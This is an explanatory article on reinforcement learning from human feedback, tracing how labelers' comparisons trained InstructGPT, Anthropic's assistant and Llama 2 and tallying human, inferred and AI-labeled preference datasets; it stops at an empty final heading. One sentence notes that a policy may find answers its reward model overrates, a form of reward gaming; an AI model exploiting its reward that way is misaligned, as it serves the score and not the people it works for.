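# How much human preference data trained the first RLHF assistants, and how much of their behavior it determined

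## How human comparisons become an assistant's behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one, and a neural network learned to predict their choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then used it to make InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions.

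The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts to help train it. Whether so few rankings could determine the behavior of such a large model depends on what the model could already do and how training used the rankings.

### The base model and the demonstrations

Training starts from a base model, which pretraining has taught only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and the most likely continuation of a question is often not an answer. One prompt in the InstructGPT dataset contained a definition of "serendipity" followed by an instruction to use the word in a sentence. GPT-3, the base model OpenAI started from, produced three more definitions, each followed by the same instruction, as if the prompt were the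 first item on a worksheet.

A base model's response can be poor even when it contains the correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes Llama 3.1 405B, a much later base model, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with other politicians, a gambling law and facts about the calendar.

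OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write and judge answers. For the serendipity prompt, a labeler wrote one sentence, in which running into Margaret and meeting Tom was "a fortunate stroke of serendipity". An answer written for the model to imitate is called a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on prompts paired with demonstrations, about 13,000 pairs for InstructGPT. It makes answers like the labelers' more probable. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, labelers preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. Training on comparisons improved the results further.

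### Comparisons and the reward model

A demonstration shows one acceptable answer and no bad ones. Writing a good answer is also more work than recognizing one, which Lambert gives as a core reason why comparison data work so well. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when grading on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical grades on synthetic tasks. A comparison only shows which answer was judged better than the others, and all of them may be wrong.

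To get more out of each prompt, OpenAI showed labelers between four and nine answers and asked them to rank the whole set. Ranking K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. These comparisons are not independent, because a labeler who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Four answers can be ranked in only 24 ways, whereas six independent either-or judgments have 64 possible outcomes. A count of comparisons taken from rankings therefore overstates how much judging people did. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model they were training overfit in a single pass, because each answer could appear in K−1 separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

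Turning choices into a score for each answer takes a statistical model. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

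The logistic function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference in points predicts who will win. Since only gaps matter, adding the same amount to every answer's score changes no prediction. OpenAI could therefore shift the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

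The formula is a convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that people can use it without claiming that human values are literally single numbers. The formula also doesn't account for carelessness, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

The reward model is a network that learns to supply these scores. OpenAI took a language model with 6 billion parameters, replaced the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to minimize

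$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here y_w is the answer the labeler preferred, y_l is the one the labeler rejected, and 𝔼 means the average over all comparisons. If the reward model scores the two answers two points apart, the loss is 0.13 when the order is correct and 2.13 when it is wrong, so training adjusts the model most strongly where it makes mistakes. If labelers kept ranking a real sentence above another definition, the scores of real sentences would rise.

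The reward model begins as a language model, so it does not have to learn from the comparisons what a sentence or a definition is. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs this way because the task requires an understanding of language. The comparisons mostly determine which of the differences it can already detect should raise a response's score.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The SFT model now becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning will change. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI ran 256,000 rounds on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no human labeling at this stage. The reward model replaces the labelers, extending their rankings to answers that none of them saw.

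A policy that chased the score alone would go wrong. In theory, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, it would end up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text. It may also find answers that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

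π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, here the SFT model. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose method InstructGPT followed, explains that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. A current textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still presents the objective in this form.

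The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the probability of each answer the starting model might give by the exponential of its score divided by β, then uses Z(x) to rescale the results so that they add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SFT model answered the serendipity prompt with a bare sentence 80% of the time and with a definition plus a sentence 20% of the time, and that the reward model scored the longer answer one point higher. The longer answer's share would rise to 40% with β at 1, and to 65% with β at 0.5.

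Under this solution, an answer that the starting model almost never gives needs a very large advantage in score to become common. In practice, PPO can also reinforce only answers that the policy produces. Both constraints favor behavior learned from pretraining and the demonstrations. But a small β greatly increases the comparisons' influence. A one-point gap in score means that labelers prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1. With β at 1, the solution multiplies the starting odds of that answer over the other by 2.7. OpenAI set β to 0.02, which makes the multiplier 2.7 to the fiftieth power, so a moderate preference among labelers could become something the assistant does almost every time.

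Real training stops short of this ideal. When Ziegler and colleagues ran a test with a known true reward, their policy was still well below the best achievable score after two million practice answers, although longer training closed most of the gap. The reweighting formula also describes InstructGPT only roughly, because the model's full objective included a term for predicting pretraining text. OpenAI added that term because PPO alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

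Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to get a simpler method. If the trained policy is the starting model reweighted by the reward, then the reward can be computed from the ratio between the two models' probabilities, up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels when two answers are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the score in the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

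After all three stages, InstructGPT answered the serendipity prompt by restating the definition and then giving a sentence of nearly forty words about a woman named Lori who stumbles on a job in marketing. The answer does what the prompt required, but it is far longer than the labeler's demonstration and repeats information already in the prompt. The extra length could come from other demonstrations, from rankings that favored fuller answers, or from GPT-3's tendencies, and one output is not enough to tell which. OpenAI did not use this prompt in reinforcement learning, because a labeler wrote it and that stage used only prompts from customers. Anything that stage contributed to the answer therefore carried over from other prompts.

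### The other routes of human influence

People shaped InstructGPT by supplying prompts, writing demonstrations, comparing outputs, instructing labelers, and choosing which trained model to keep. Some later systems add written rules for an AI labeler to apply.

Prompts determine what the training covers. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model. For most of the project, those customers were selected from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees, a bias that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Before customers were sending many instructions, the labelers wrote prompts themselves.

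The researchers had the most influence through their instructions to labelers. They wrote the guidelines, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and selected labelers partly by how well their judgments matched the researchers' own. For the training data, they told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and for the final evaluations they reversed that order. Such instructions can determine a behavior that the comparisons only pass on to the model, and someone who only counted labels would wrongly credit that behavior to the comparisons. For example, InstructGPT tends to hedge on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, the admission of uncertainty.

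Rafailov and colleagues describe methods in which a language model replaces human labelers, producing the preference labels by following a rubric that people write. A rubric of a few sentences can then guide any number of comparisons.

Human judgments also helped determine which of the many candidate models from training were kept. OpenAI trained its largest policies at two learning rates, collected human ratings of the results and kept the versions with the highest ratings. It chose among SFT models by the reward model's score, so human comparisons influenced even the choice among models trained to imitate demonstrations.

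The assistant's behavior also depends on the base model, which is shaped by the choice of training text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of InstructGPT, suggests that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. Even so, its influence could be large, because selecting among things a model can already do may take little training and still change nearly every answer. Lambert also holds that the training after pretraining extracts and amplifies behaviors already present in the base model, but he rejects the claim that its effects are superficial. This leaves open how much of the assistant's behavior came from the comparisons rather than from the base model or another source.

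## What the developers reported: InstructGPT, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and Llama 2

The number of comparisons limits how much of the assistants' behavior they could have determined, but the published numbers are hard to compare. Developers have counted prompts, choices, pairs of answers and "annotations", and have handled ties, repeated labels and test data differently. For InstructGPT alone, the correct figure could be 33,000 or several hundred thousand, depending on what is counted.

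### The precursors

Christiano and colleagues needed little feedback for each task. They trained simulated robots on 700 human comparisons per task and Atari agents on 5,500 per game. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied in under an hour. Hired contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair of clips. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36, assuming five hours of work at the US minimum wage.

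Training on text took more labels. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 labels to teach a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a style of writing, and 60,000 to teach summarization. Each label recorded which of four texts a person thought best. For 5% of the questions, the total includes labels from five different people, so 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 distinct questions. Agreement between people was low. On four-way choices, where guessing gives 25%, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

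OpenAI put much more work into the labelers for its next summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It trained them, gave them regular feedback and let the weakest ones go. It collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries, to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. When three labelers judged the same pair, the majority's choice matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label. OpenAI still collected only one label for most pairs, because it wanted as many comparisons as possible.

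The researchers did not agree with each other much more than the labelers did. Their agreement was about 65% on the hardest pairs but about 95% on pairs they had discussed. This suggests some disagreements occurred because one researcher noticed something another had missed, though discussion can also make people conform.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons from 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half the data. They used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train the final reward models and kept the rest for evaluation. Each comparison took about ten minutes because the contractors had to check whether the references supported the answer, so the full set took about 3,600 hours. At the wage Christiano and colleagues assumed, that work would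 cost about $26,000. This is more than a hundred times as much per label as judging video clips, so the number of comparisons is a poor guide to how much thought went into them.

### InstructGPT: 33,207 ranked prompts

The figures usually cited for InstructGPT are counts of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues list 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations, 33,207 with ranked answers, and 31,144 unlabeled ones for reinforcement learning.

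Labelers wrote 11,295 of the demonstration prompts, or 89%, and customers wrote the other 1,430. Most of the prompts for the rankings came from customers, who wrote 26,584, or 80%, while labelers wrote 6,623. If InstructGPT handled customers' requests better after training on the rankings, some of the improvement may have come from the prompts rather than from the labelers' judgments.

The demonstration count also overstates how much the labelers wrote. Early in the project, they would write an instruction with several examples, and OpenAI built multiple training items from it by drawing different examples. Most demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Multiplying the average lengths by the counts gives about 620,000 tokens for all the demonstrations, including those held out for validation.

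The rankings can produce many more pairs than prompts. The 33,207 prompts would yield 199,242 pairs if labelers had ranked four answers to each, and 1,195,452 if they had ranked nine. Ouyang and colleagues state only that the pairs outnumber the prompts by an order of magnitude. Five answers per prompt would fit that description, giving ten pairs each and about 332,000 in total. Any count based on the number of answers ranked would be somewhat too high, because OpenAI dropped ties, which it had encouraged labelers to use when two answers were about equally good.

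This is why people cite both "33,000" and "hundreds of thousands of comparisons." The number of independent judgments differs from both. It is between 100,000 and 266,000, again before removing ties, counting only the comparisons between neighboring answers in each ranking, which determine all the others.

All these figures leave out the validation data, which is unusually large. Labelers ranked answers to another 17,887 prompts that OpenAI used to check the reward model rather than to train it, so they did about 50% more ranking than the training count includes.

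The 40 or so labelers came from Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. To limit costs, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. Where OpenAI could check, the training labelers, who had been chosen through a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not gone through the test and supplied no training data agreed more often, 77.3% of the time.

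The customers were a much larger group. They contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each to the reward model's training set, which implies about 5,000 customers. In the ranking data, 45.6% of requests were for open-ended writing and only 8.4% were for chat. A language classifier identified about 96% of the whole dataset as English, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more. The data therefore contained little direct evidence about what people preferred in other languages or in long conversations.

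### Anthropic: about 162,000 comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured their dataset in pairs of responses. Crowdworkers talked with models that mostly had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two responses, chose one and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so the full dataset came from roughly 40,000 conversations. Comparisons from the same conversation share a topic, a crowdworker and much of their text, so they vary less than the same number of comparisons on separate questions would.

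The crowdworkers did two kinds of task. For helpfulness, they asked for assistance and chose the better response. For red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic collected the comparisons in three stages, using better models each time:

- The base data contain 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The model at this stage had learned to act as if its prompt always contained sample conversations with a good assistant, a technique called context distillation.
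- The next set contains 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. Here the system wrote several candidate responses, most often 16, and used an early reward model to select among them. This is called rejection sampling.
- The last set contains 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming. Its responses came from models already trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated about once a week for five weeks.

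The three sets contain about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Most of the paper's experiments used only the first two sets, or about 140,000 comparisons, because Anthropic was still collecting the third. Only the final "online" models used all 162,000.

The harmlessness data were also less useful than one would expect from their quantity. A crowdworker who picks the worse of two responses shows that the other is preferable, but it may still be bad. This choice also steers the conversation toward more harmful exchanges, which makes good responses to difficult requests less likely to appear. Bai and colleagues concluded that the method was useful for exploring bad behavior but probably not ideal for teaching good behavior, and they recommended that other developers have people choose the better response.

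People made more judgments than the 162,000 in the dataset. The interface asked how strongly they preferred their choice, and Anthropic discarded every comparison with the weakest rating, then treated the rest as equal. OpenAI's summarization team had found that low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still better to keep than to drop, so Anthropic may have discarded some usable information.

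Anthropic began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole project, they supplied an average of about 6,500 comparisons each. Anthropic chose which workers to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety, without checking whether their choices matched anyone else's. It also hired people through Upwork.

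Anthropic gave these workers much less guidance than OpenAI gave its labelers. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, although it told them that lying isn't helpful. It did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses that contained broken links. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually hard, since their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Even so, one would expect lower agreement when twenty people apply their own definitions. A dataset like this reflects the average preference of a few prolific workers instead of a written standard.

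Anthropic's assistant also differed from InstructGPT in having no supervised stage based on labelers' demonstrations. After context distillation, Anthropic fine-tuned it only with reinforcement learning. This makes it easier to judge what comparisons can do, because the assistant's behavior cannot have come from labelers' own writing. It could still have come from the base model or from the sample conversations used for context distillation.

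### Llama 2: 1.4 million comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023) described a family of Meta models with up to 70 billion parameters, and a much larger labeling effort. Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data, then found that a smaller number of carefully written examples worked better than millions from other sources. It stopped after collecting 27,540 annotations, each a prompt with a written answer. Its researchers had compared 180 human answers with the model's own, found that the model's were often just as good, and concluded that annotators' time was better spent comparing answers.

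Meta then collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and rated the chosen response as "significantly better," "better," "slightly better," or "negligibly better or unsure." Annotators could not declare a tie, so even those with no real preference produced a comparison. OpenAI would have dropped many of these cases as ties, and Anthropic as weak preferences.

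The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. More than half of the total came from the final four. Meta wanted each batch to include responses from its latest models, because a reward model becomes less accurate when it scores responses unlike those it was trained on. But as the models improved, the two responses in each comparison became harder to tell apart, and the share of "negligibly better or unsure" ratings rose sharply and was highest in the largest batches.

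The reward model learned little from those near-ties that it could apply to new examples. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the preference was strong, but only 54.7% of the time when it was negligible, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Meta tried to make use of the ratings by changing the reward model's loss:

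$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences, so the model must separate the two scores further before its loss becomes small. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest rating. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5% without a margin to 62.9% with these margins and 63.0% with smaller ones.

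Meta also discarded some of its annotators' choices. In the safety data, annotators marked which response they preferred and whether each was safe. Meta excluded every comparison in which someone had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that safer responses would also be better. Of the remaining comparisons, 47% had two safe responses, 35% had two unsafe ones, and 18% had a safe response preferred to an unsafe one. Because the excluded choices could not influence the reward model, the resulting preference for safety was partly Meta's decision, even though it appears in the data as human choices.

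Meta also reported a larger total of about 2.9 million comparisons, including roughly 1.5 million from existing datasets. More than two thirds of those 1.5 million came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The printed total is 2,919,326, but the table's rows add up to 2,920,903. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety on different mixtures of this data, and neither used all of it. The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount sampled from the remaining data.

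The agreement figures that people quote for Llama 2 come from its final evaluations, not from the training labels. Three annotators compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, and Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were about equally good. Because of the correction, these values cannot be compared with OpenAI's 72.6% as if they were percentages.

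### What the counts have in common

The table gives the headline number for each system. Agreement is between labelers unless it says otherwise.

| System | Largest model | Unit counted | Number | Labelers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 summarizer (2019) | 774 million parameters | Choice of the best of four | 60,000 | Contractors from Scale AI | 46% with researchers on Reddit summaries; chance is 25% |
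| OpenAI summarizer (2020) | 6.7 billion | Pair of summaries | 64,832 | Contractors from three companies | 72% |
| WebGPT (2021) | 175 billion | Pair of answers with references | 21,548 | 56 | 73% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 175 billion | Prompt with four to nine ranked answers | 33,207 | About 40 | 72.6% |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | 52 billion | Pair of responses in a conversation | About 162,000 | About 20 supplied about 80% | About 63% with researchers |
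| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | 70 billion | Pair of responses, no ties allowed | 1,418,091 | A growing pool hired through vendors | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55, final evaluations only |

By these numbers, Llama 2 had 43 times as much preference data as InstructGPT. Counted in pairs, it had about 1.2 to 7 times as much, before subtracting the ties InstructGPT dropped. Anthropic's dataset looks five times as large as InstructGPT's in the table, but it contains fewer pairs than the lowest estimate for InstructGPT before ties are dropped.

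Reported sizes differ even for the same dataset. Meta counted 176,625 comparisons in OpenAI's summarization data, while OpenAI had reported 64,832 and released its evaluation data alongside them. Meta counted 13,333 comparisons for WebGPT, although Nakano and colleagues had collected 21,548.

The agreement rates also depend on how ties were counted. When OpenAI's summarization team measured agreement between labelers and researchers, it left out cases in which either person was indifferent. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. The rates of 72% to 73% for OpenAI's three later projects are therefore less comparable than they appear, though all imply that two people often disagreed about which answer was better.

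Developers also collected much more from each person than they used. WebGPT's contractors could mark individual claims as supported or unsupported and rate the answers on several qualities, but training used only their final verdict and treated "much better" the same as "better". InstructGPT's labelers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and noted problems such as invented facts or harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used only their ranking of the answers. Llama 2's annotators mostly gave one choice and one rating per pair. The two responses in an average pair contained about 470 tokens, so the full set held some 660 million tokens of responses.

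The developers of all three assistants generally trained their reward models on each comparison only once. OpenAI and Meta both found that more passes over the data led to overfitting. The comparison counts are therefore close to the number of times a reward model learned from a human judgment, apart from the extra pairs that come from rankings.

### Later disclosures

The preference data for GPT-4 and Llama 3 is harder to compare because OpenAI and Meta published less about it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed the use of RLHF but withheld details of the dataset and training method, citing competition and safety. Meta's model card for Llama 3 (2024) reported more than 10 million human-annotated fine-tuning examples, in addition to public instruction datasets. The card did not give separate counts for demonstrations and comparisons, so it does not show how much the preference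 data had grown from Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons.

Nvidia used far fewer human-annotated examples for its 340-billion-parameter model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of about 20,000 after pretraining, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference training. Language models generated more than 98% of the data for those stages. The two large assistants were released within a few months of each other, but the numbers of human-annotated examples their developers reported differed about 500-fold.

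## Open preference datasets and how much of them is human

Anthropic made its preference dataset public, but OpenAI kept InstructGPT's rankings private and Meta did the same with Llama 2's comparisons, so most open models learned from other collections. Some of these contain millions of pairs, more than any of the three developers reported collecting. But for most of those pairs, a language model chose the better answer or someone inferred it from upvotes on a website.

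### Datasets that people labeled

Anthropic's release, HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Crowdworkers chose between answers written by Anthropic's models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that about 73% of the dataset is helpfulness comparisons and that developers had used it to train more than 200 models. Each record contains only the chosen and rejected conversations, without the crowdworker's identity or the strength of the preference, so outsiders cannot check how much a few prolific workers influenced the labels.

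More than 13,500 volunteers did all the work for OpenAssistant Conversations (2023). They wrote prompts, played the assistant or ranked replies, and produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The dataset also has 461,292 quality ratings, but these are labels on single messages, such as whether a message was spam, not comparisons between replies.

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 is much smaller and took more work per label. It has 10,681 prompts, each with two answers, mostly from language models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia added direct comparisons to the original ratings. The vendor Scale AI gave each pair to three to five annotators, who chose an answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained the choice in writing. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

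Nvidia then averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair. It dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, and another 22% where the average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. At three to five judgments per pair, the full set before filtering would have taken roughly 32,000 to 53,000 judgments, far more human work than the final count suggests.

The filtering also raised the measured agreement between annotators. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like Meta's AC2, rose from 0.49 for the raw judgments to 0.88 for the final set. Much of that increase was inevitable because Nvidia had discarded the judgments that disagreed most, so 0.49 is the better measure of how well the annotators originally agreed.

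A successor, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), has more than 40,000 human-labeled pairs, including pairs for coding, science and multilingual tasks. In *Preference Data*, Lambert names it and its predecessor as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Other projects tried to reach more kinds of people. For the academic dataset PRISM (2024), 1,500 participants from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored 68,371 answers. By comparison, about 40 people ranked InstructGPT's answers. PRISM's participants scored each answer separately, so researchers who want comparisons have to derive them from the scores. Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) has almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries.

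Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, has collected far more human votes than any of these. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or a tie. In 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. It also ranks models that make images and videos, so some of the votes are probably not about chat. Arena has published little of this data for others to train on. Its 2023 release had 33,000 conversations with votes, and a 2025 release had about 140,000, less than 0.2% of the 2026 vote total.

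### Labels inferred from votes on websites

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, each pair replying to the same question or request. The preferences are inferred from Reddit scores, without anyone comparing the two comments for the dataset. A comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but has a higher score. An older comment has had longer to collect votes, so its higher score could simply reflect its age.

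The votes are real human judgments, and a single pair may reflect hundreds of them. But a labeler compares two answers, while a Reddit user can upvote a comment because it is funny, or because they agree with it, without having read the other one. Reddit users also wrote all the answers, so the pairs show which human comments were popular and contain few of a language model's typical mistakes.

Inferred labels were already common in the data for early assistants. Most of the existing comparisons that Meta listed for Llama 2 came from Stack Exchange, where users' votes determine the scores. Meta's larger total therefore includes about a million labels that no annotator made.

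### Labels from language models

UltraFeedback (2023) replaced human annotators with GPT-4. It contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers usually turn the scores into one pair per prompt by matching the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, which gives about 60,000 pairs. Using every possible pair would give up to six times as many from the same scores.

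GPT-4, rather than people, made all the preference judgments in Nectar (2023), a dataset from researchers at Berkeley. It ranked seven answers to each of about 183,000 prompts. Each ranking gives 21 pairs, so the dataset yields about 3.8 million comparisons. That is more than six times the roughly 600,000 in the human-labeled sets described above combined, counting Arena's two public releases but not its private votes.

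People also supplied only a minority of the labels in the largest mixtures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 40 million public pairs, of which people had originally labeled fewer than one million, or under 2.5%. TuluDPO has 272,898 pairs from at least seven sources, including UltraFeedback, and language models wrote the answers and supplied most of the labels. The smaller ORPO mixture has 44,218 pairs, also from existing datasets. Unified Feedback puts HH-RLHF, OpenAI's summarization and WebGPT comparisons, and Arena votes in the same format as UltraFeedback and Nectar. Someone who trains on such a mixture without checking the sources could easily describe all of it as human feedback.

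Cost explains much of the shift. Lambert's example of a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000. The data typically arrives over about six weeks, and he expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches. He also stresses that the answers need to come from the model in training or a closely related one, as they did in Meta's weekly batches. The answers in a public dataset are fixed and usually come from other models, whereas an AI judge can label a new model's answers whenever needed.

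Some pairs can be labeled without anyone judging them, because the way they were made determines which answer is preferred. Code-Preference-Pairs contains more than 55,000 pairs of programs in which one version works and the other has a deliberately inserted bug. Lambert describes a similar method for instructions, in which a model writes a poem about a goldfish with and without the rule that every sentence must start with "g", and the poem written with the rule becomes the preferred answer.

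| Kind of label | Dataset | Count and unit | What determined the preference | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | HH-RLHF | 169,352 pairs | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models |
| Human | OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages, with rankings of replies | Volunteers | Volunteers |
| Human | HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 pairs | Usually three to five annotators per pair | Mostly language models |
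| Human | HelpSteer3-Preference | More than 40,000 pairs | Annotators | Language models |
| Human | PRISM | 68,371 scored answers | 1,500 participants | 21 language models |
| Human | Community Alignment | Almost 200,000 comparisons | Annotators in five countries | Language models |
| Human | Arena | More than 82 million votes, mostly unreleased | Visitors | Language models |
| Inferred | SHP | About 385,000 pairs | Reddit scores and the order of comments | Reddit users |
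| AI | UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts with four scored answers | GPT-4 | 17 language models |
| AI | Nectar | About 183,000 rankings, or 3.8 million pairs | GPT-4 | Mostly language models |
| Mostly AI | TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mostly language models | Language models |
| Mostly AI | ORPO mixture | 44,218 pairs | Mostly language models | Mostly language models |
| Mixed | Unified Feedback | Combines earlier datasets | People and language models | People and language models |
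| By construction | Code-Preference-Pairs | More than 55,000 pairs | An inserted bug | Synthetic code |

### How AI labels carry human judgments

AI labels still depend on people, because GPT-4 learned from human writing in pretraining and then from human comparisons. If GPT-4 scores polite, clearly structured answers higher, that may come partly from the preferences of OpenAI's labelers. A model trained on UltraFeedback can then pick up those preferences even if its developer hired no annotators. OpenAI withheld the number of human comparisons used to train GPT-4, so nobody can convert UltraFeedback's 64,000 sets of GPT-4 scores into an equivalent number of human judgments.

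The written criteria are another human contribution. UltraFeedback had GPT-4 score truthfulness and honesty as well as helpfulness, and described what each score meant. Such a rubric resembles the instructions OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labelers, except that no human labeler's taste affects how it is applied. Human labels can also guide an AI judge as examples in its prompt. Liu and colleagues gave their judges up to eight such examples.

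People also supplied many of the prompts. TuluDPO draws on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so users influenced which situations the training covered, although they did not choose the preferred answers.

An AI-labeled dataset therefore still contains some human contribution. But its labels come from one model applying one set of criteria, so the model's errors recur throughout the dataset. Another 100,000 labels from the same judge cover new prompts and answers without adding another person's view. If the judge favors whichever answer it sees first, that bias can affect the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues found a small position bias among HelpSteer2's human annotators, who preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They cite earlier work that found position bias of between 25% and 75% when GPT-4 and Claude acted as judges.

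### What audits found

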